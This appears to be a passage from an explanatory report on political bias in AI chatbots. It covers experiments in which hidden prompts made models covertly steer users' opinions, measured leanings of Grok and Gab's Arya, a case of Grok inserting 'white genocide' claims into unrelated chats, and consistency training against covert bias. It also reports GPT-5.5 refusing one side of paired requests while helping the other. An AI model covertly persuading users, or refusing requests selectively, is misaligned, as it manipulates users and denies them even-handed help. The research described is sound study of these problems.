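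An instruction can also lose its effect. When people argued strongly against the assistant's side, GPT-3 began to follow their opinion, so Jakesch and colleagues inserted a second hidden prompt just before the writer's latest sentence. They had also tried fine-tuning, but the tuned models did not consistently take the intended side. Later experiments produced much stronger shifts through tuning, so this failure may have been due to the methods of the time.

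Velez and colleagues point out that post-training can make a model more persuasive. They did not attempt this with their instruction, so their result does not set an upper limit on what a company could achieve. But people who used the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users might succeed in more conversations but also lose more customers.

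### Products with a declared viewpoint

Grok and Gab's Arya are the best-known chatbots promoted by their makers as alternatives to liberal AI. Tests in 2026 placed Grok to the right of its competitors but differed on which way it leans. In Schaul's test for the Washington Post in June, Grok gave the most right-leaning answers but still leaned left more often than right. In May, the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Grok's biased answers tilted mainly to the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted to the left.

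These results are compatible if Grok leans left on some kinds of question and right on others. They also measure different things. Forum AI's result describes the direction of only the answers it judged biased, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot's answers as a whole.

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models writing tasks on 107 proposals from voting-advice quizzes before Sweden's parliamentary election. Combining each proposal with 77 kinds of task and three framings (neutral, positive and negative) produced 148,302 texts. Grok differed most from the other models on topics such as migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party, but the differences in each model's distance from the eight parties were not statistically significant, so this does not show that any model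 favours that party.

In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), study co-author Moa Johansson connects Grok's answers to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The texts are consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it, because the experiment compared finished models and did not examine how Grok's developer, xAI, trained it.

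Hvylya's *Grok nudges right, GPT nudges left* describes a Financial Times analysis of conversations with simulated users on 61 topics. Grok steered users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. As a result, Grok moved hardline conservatives to the left, and the other three moved far-left users to the right. A chatbot's effect therefore depends on both the user's starting position and the chatbot's leaning.

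Arya is harder to place, because Brookings' multiple-choice quizzes put it on the right but Schaul's test of written answers put it on the left. Gab may have changed how Arya describes its politics without changing much of what it writes, perhaps because the underlying model already leaned left. The tests' different formats could also explain the difference in results.

The companies have mainly announced the purpose of these products. Brookings inferred from Grok's answers that fine-tuning had moved it to the right. Tests of a finished chatbot can't show how much of its lean comes from partisan training data, the raters' preferences, the base model or the system prompt.

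A sudden change in a model's answers can suggest where a bias comes from. Velez and colleagues mention that in May 2025 Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A new instruction is a more plausible explanation than a trained-in political outlook, which would be more likely to show up in answers about related subjects. Asking Grok the same questions with and without its system prompt would be a better test, because any lean that remained without the prompt would have to come from the weights.

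### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Some ways of reducing bias, such as freezing the neurons that carry a general political leaning or mixing in general data, require access to the model's training. Detecting bias requires only the model's answers, but one answer is often not enough. For example, a critical essay about a politician may look reasonable until someone compares it with the model's response to the same request about a politician from the other party.

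Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, use such pairs to look for what they call covert political bias. When they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, it wrote a long list of harms. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and instead criticized particular laws, movements and interpretations. In their test, they use 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, and ask for arguments for and against each.

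A model judge then gives two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it compares the framing of the two answers in a pair, looking for differences such as caveats added for only one side. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. The second name is misleading because the score averages these ratings rather than comparing them. A model that fully helps one side and refuses the other would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helps both.

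Political Consistency Training turns these ideas into rewards. Phan and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen 3, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using about 500 prompts for each goal. On the helpfulness prompts, training rewards direct, substantial answers more than hedging or refusals.

For each topic used to train balance, Gemini writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A judge then places Qwen's answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right), with the highest reward at 3, midway between Gemini's two answers. The reward for balance is multiplied by a reward for helpfulness, so the model gets little reward for avoiding the question. For example, if a balanced but evasive answer scored 1 for balance and 0.2 for helpfulness, its total reward would be 0.2. A slightly slanted but substantial answer that scored 0.5 for balance and 1 for helpfulness would get 0.5.

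The table includes a third score, Even-handedness, from a separate public test of whether a model helps both sides or declines both.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen 3, after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
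| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

The trained Qwen beat every other model on all three scores. The improvement in Even-handedness is the best evidence that the training generalises, because that test's prompts differ substantially from those used in training. The first two scores use the researchers' own definition of bias, which the training rewarded and which the other companies' models were not built to match. GPT-5.5 did the scoring, so the result does not depend on using Gemini for both training and scoring. The trained Qwen's Sentiment Consistency was 61.5%, so the judge still found bias in a good share of the pairs.

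Grok's versions differed widely in Sentiment Consistency. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest of the commercial models, at 47.4%, and Grok 4.3 scored lowest. Results for one version may therefore be a poor guide to the next. The scores show only that a model treats the two sides differently, not which side it favours.

Phan and colleagues also tested an alternative that needs no training, a system prompt Anthropic published to make Claude even-handed. The prompt raised Sentiment Consistency but lowered Helpfulness Consistency by about as much.

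### Is equal treatment the right standard?

Judging a model by whether it treats opposing prompts alike assumes that both sides of each pair deserve the same treatment. Phan and colleagues pair Obama with Reagan, but the two presidents had different records, so an accurate criticism of one may be longer or harsher than an accurate criticism of the other. If the evidence on a policy mostly supports one side, a model arguing for the other side has to add more caveats or leave out something true. Phan and colleagues reply that their training affects only contested questions and leaves consensus positions alone. But people disagree about which questions are contested. In an earlier audit, model judges disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus on climate change counts as taking a position.

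The midpoint also depends on who defines the two ends. If Gemini's left-leaning answers are mild and its right-leaning ones extreme, an answer halfway between them will be right of centre, and Qwen will learn to treat it as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked for this asymmetry but acknowledge that the trained model would inherit any that remained. Their topics come from American and other Western politics, and a single left–right scale is a poor fit for a country such as Sweden, which has eight parties in parliament. Bruinsma and colleagues note that political neutrality has several meanings, some of which conflict, and that removing all political judgement from a model may be neither possible nor desirable.

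Even a perfectly measured midpoint may not be what most people want. If 80% of the public supports a policy, an answer halfway between support and opposition represents neither the majority nor the minority. Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, possibly one simulated by language models. Such an assembly is a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending a policy. Its views would have a better claim to represent the public than the midpoint does, but only if any simulated citizens reason as real ones would.
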